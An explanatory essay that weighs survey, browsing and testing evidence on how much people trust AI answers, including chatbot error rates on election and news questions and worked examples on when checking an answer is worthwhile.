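People can tell a pollster that they distrust AI and still act on its answers, so questions about behaviour are a useful check on stated trust. Gillespie and colleagues asked employees who use AI at work how often they had relied on its output without evaluating it. 66% said they had done so, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The figures were higher for students who use AI in their studies.

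These totals count everyone who has ever done these things, including people who answered "rarely". The table separates the "rarely" group from people who answered "sometimes", "often" or "very often".

| Group and behaviour | Rarely | Sometimes or more often | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees: relied on AI output without evaluating it | 24% | 42% | 66% |
| Employees: made mistakes due to AI | 25% | 31% | 56% |
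| Employees: put in less effort because of AI | 21% | 51% | 72% |
| Students: relied on AI output without evaluating it | 27% | 49% | 76% |
| Students: made mistakes due to AI | 26% | 39% | 65% |
| Students: put in less effort because of AI | 21% | 60% | 81% |

While 66% of employees have at least once relied on AI output without checking it, the 42% who do so at least sometimes are better evidence of a habit. In answer to another question, 56% of employees said they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always, and 4% said they never do. An employee who usually verifies can belong to both the 56% and the 66%, so the 66% doesn't show that two in three employees usually accept AI's answers unchecked.

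People who don't check an AI answer trust it too much only if the answer is too unreliable for their purpose. An employee may accept an AI's suggested slide title without much thought and still check every number on the slide. The survey questions don't separate these cases.

The mistakes are stronger evidence, because an error got through. Gillespie and colleagues think most came from false or invented content, though some employees may have misread a correct answer. The true share is probably higher than 56%, since people can report only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and some will be too embarrassed to admit them. But the survey doesn't compare these mistakes with the ones people make without AI, and an employee could make an occasional mistake because of AI and still make fewer overall. Among employees whose organisations use AI, 58% said it had improved the quality or accuracy of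 work and decisions, and 10% said it had made them worse.

Stated trust seems to affect how carefully people check AI output. Gillespie and colleagues modelled critical engagement, which includes verifying output and considering a tool's limitations. Employees who trusted AI more engaged less critically (a coefficient of −0.24, with other influences held constant), while those who rated their own AI knowledge and skills more highly engaged more critically (0.41). All the answers come from one survey, so the direction of cause is uncertain. People who rarely check may also keep their trust because they rarely discover errors.

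Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%). They were also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use, which includes breaking company rules (63% against 46%). Their heavier use of AI explains only part of that difference.

In the KPMG study, 55% of respondents said they could judge the accuracy of AI responses, although 61% had no AI training, so at least 16% were both confident and untrained. These people aren't necessarily overconfident, because an accountant, for example, can recognise a wrong answer about tax without AI training. To find out whether the confidence is justified, researchers would have to test whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

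### Clicks after AI search summaries

Browsing records don't depend on people's memory or honesty. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of those visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

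People rarely open the sources behind an AI summary, at least straight away. This does not clearly show that they trust the summary too much, because some may have ignored it and others may have wanted only a quick fact. Google also shows summaries more often for searches phrased as full questions, which may need fewer clicks. Even without a summary, people clicked on a result in fewer than one in six visits.

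Users' own accounts suggest more checking. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Both this figure and Pew's can be right because this one is a share of people and Pew's is a share of visits, and someone who opens a link after one answer in fifty can truthfully say she clicks through.

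### Medical scans and second opinions

When Quinnipiac asked Americans about an AI tool proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 14% still chose the human alone, 3% chose the AI alone and 81% chose both. The 14% are the clearest evidence that some people trust AI too little.

Wanting both an AI and a doctor is reasonable if they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 patients have a tumour, and the AI misses 10 of them and the doctor misses 20. If the doctor is no more likely to miss the AI's 10 than any others, she will catch eight of them. Adding the doctor therefore cuts the number of missed tumours from 10 to two, even though she is less accurate than the AI.

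A second reader also adds false alarms. If the AI and the doctor each wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients, and their false alarms are unrelated, together they will flag nearly 10%. If the doctor misses the same faint tumours as the AI, she adds false alarms without catching anything new. The combination could do worse than the AI alone if the doctor has the final say and often overrules the AI when it is right.

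The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting for the Quinnipiac University Poll, took the wish for a human second opinion as a sign of low trust in AI. That is probably true of some respondents, but others may have reasoned as in the example above, or wanted a person who could explain the result and take responsibility for it. Respondents who doubt AI may also not have accepted the pollster's premise, "if it were proven." Americans are split on AI in health care, with 45% expecting more harm than good and 43% expecting more good than harm.

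People give similar answers when they aren't told that AI is more accurate. Gillespie and colleagues asked employees how much say humans and AI should have in managers' decisions about matters such as hiring and pay. The most popular option, chosen by 45%, was a split of three-quarters human and one-quarter AI. Another 14% chose humans alone, and 2% chose AI alone. Quinnipiac asked different people about different decisions, but the similar results suggest that much of the demand for human involvement doesn't depend on beliefs about accuracy.

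### How often the answers are wrong

Several groups tested chatbots on voting questions before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, covers seven AI services, including ChatGPT and Google's search summaries. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match the wording people really type. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going to the polls on the wrong day.

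Error rates varied widely by service. On voting questions, ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated answers one time in ten, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and Anthropic's Claude one in three. Anthropic said that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. A level of trust that suits one chatbot could therefore be far too high for another.

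The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, reached a similar overall figure in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). It found that 12% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the date of a 3 November election as 4 November.

Other testers got very different results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error in a test by the company Forum AI. Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers across all its election questions. The two tests covered different chatbots and questions, and the judges may have differed in what they counted as an error, so no single number can represent AI's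 accuracy on elections, let alone on everything people ask about.

One of the largest international tests of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

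The 45% includes answers with poor sourcing (31%) or too little context (14%) as well as those with significant accuracy problems (20%), so it is not an error rate. The chatbots were also asked to use the broadcasters' material where possible, so sourcing counted for more in the test than it would for most users. The broadcasters have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

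The chatbots did much worse on harder questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Users got little warning of which answers were weak. Across the whole test, including extra questions on local topics, the chatbots declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

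The EBU and BBC test is now about a year and a half old, and AI companies have released several generations of models since. The share of answers in the BBC's own sample with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in its first round of testing, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. CyberScoop reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious election errors of earlier models, though they still give voters less complete information than state and local sources do. People who distrust chatbots because of early errors may be judging them by models that have since been replaced.

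The broadcasters also see signs that people trust AI too much. In a separate BBC survey, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35. None of the chatbots in the news test was accurate enough to justify complete trust. But summarising a document that the user supplies is usually easier than answering a question about a developing news story, and respondents may have been thinking of the easier task. The BBC result is also hard to reconcile with the KPMG study, in which only 42% of British respondents were at least somewhat willing to trust AI.

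### How much trust a 14% error rate warrants

If a chatbot gets 14% of answers wrong, the figure for voting questions, a user with well-calibrated trust would expect an average of nearly three errors in every 20 answers. If each error is independent of the others, the chance that all 20 answers are correct is 0.86^20, or about 5%. Someone who accepts all 20 without checking therefore has about a 95% chance of accepting at least one error.

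AI errors tend to cluster by topic. A chatbot with an old copy of one state's election rules may get several questions about that state wrong and do well on the rest. For the same average number of errors, clustering makes it more likely that a given user gets no wrong answers. A user who checks a few answers on one topic and finds them correct also learns little about how accurate the chatbot is on another.

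Yet 86% of the answers are right. In general, 27% of Americans say that AI information can be trusted "hardly ever". Someone who said the same of these answers would be badly mistaken if she meant that most of them were wrong. Even Claude got two answers in three right in the nonprofit's test.

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on both how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that looking up the official rule takes two minutes and always reveals any error. At a 14% error rate, checking is worth the time if acting on a wrong answer would do more harm than losing about 14 minutes, because 14% of 14 minutes is roughly two minutes. By this rule, a voter should check a registration deadline, since a mistake could keep her from voting, but needn't check when the polling station was built, even if she thinks the chatbot is equally accurate on both questions.

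### Use without trust

Jaiswal sees a contradiction in the Quinnipiac results because 51% of Americans have used AI to research topics they are curious about, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% trust its information at least most of the time. The 51% who have used AI for research and the 76% who trust it only some of the time or hardly ever add up to 127%, so at least 27% of Americans must be in both groups.

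These people may be using AI where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Curiosity is the most common reason for use in the poll, and when people ask out of curiosity, a mistake such as a wrong date for a castle rarely matters. In the same poll, 28% have had AI write something for them and 24% have used it to create images, and they can see whether the result is what they wanted.

The KPMG data on employees support this view. Trust and use are correlated at work (0.53). But when Gillespie and colleagues held other influences constant, trust had almost no link with how often employees used AI (a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.46 for AI knowledge and skills). It had a much stronger link with how critically they engaged with the output. Among otherwise similar employees, those who distrust AI use it about as often as the rest but check it more. This difference between the two links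 may be somewhat exaggerated, because people who trust AI also tend to rate their AI skills highly, so some of the effect of trust may be counted as an effect of skill.

Some people may use AI because they feel they have to. Almost half of employees (48%) worried about being left behind if they didn't use it at work, and those under more strain reported more careless use. An employee with a deadline may know that an answer needs checking and send it anyway. Her use of AI wouldn't show that she trusts it, and any errors in the answer might cause harm.

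Low stakes can't explain all the uses of AI in the Quinnipiac poll either. One American in five has used AI for medical advice, where a mistake can be serious. The share who have used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27% in a year, and a faulty calculation can be hard to spot in a finished chart. Some of these users may check the results carefully or take them to an expert, but the poll didn't measure this.

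Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of the experts who judged answers for Forum AI, reports a 2026 poll of voters who had used or might use AI for political information. In the poll, 43% said they would use AI to check claims, and 44% said they would use it to summarise news or political topics. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true will probably miss the chatbot's mistakes unless she opens the sources.
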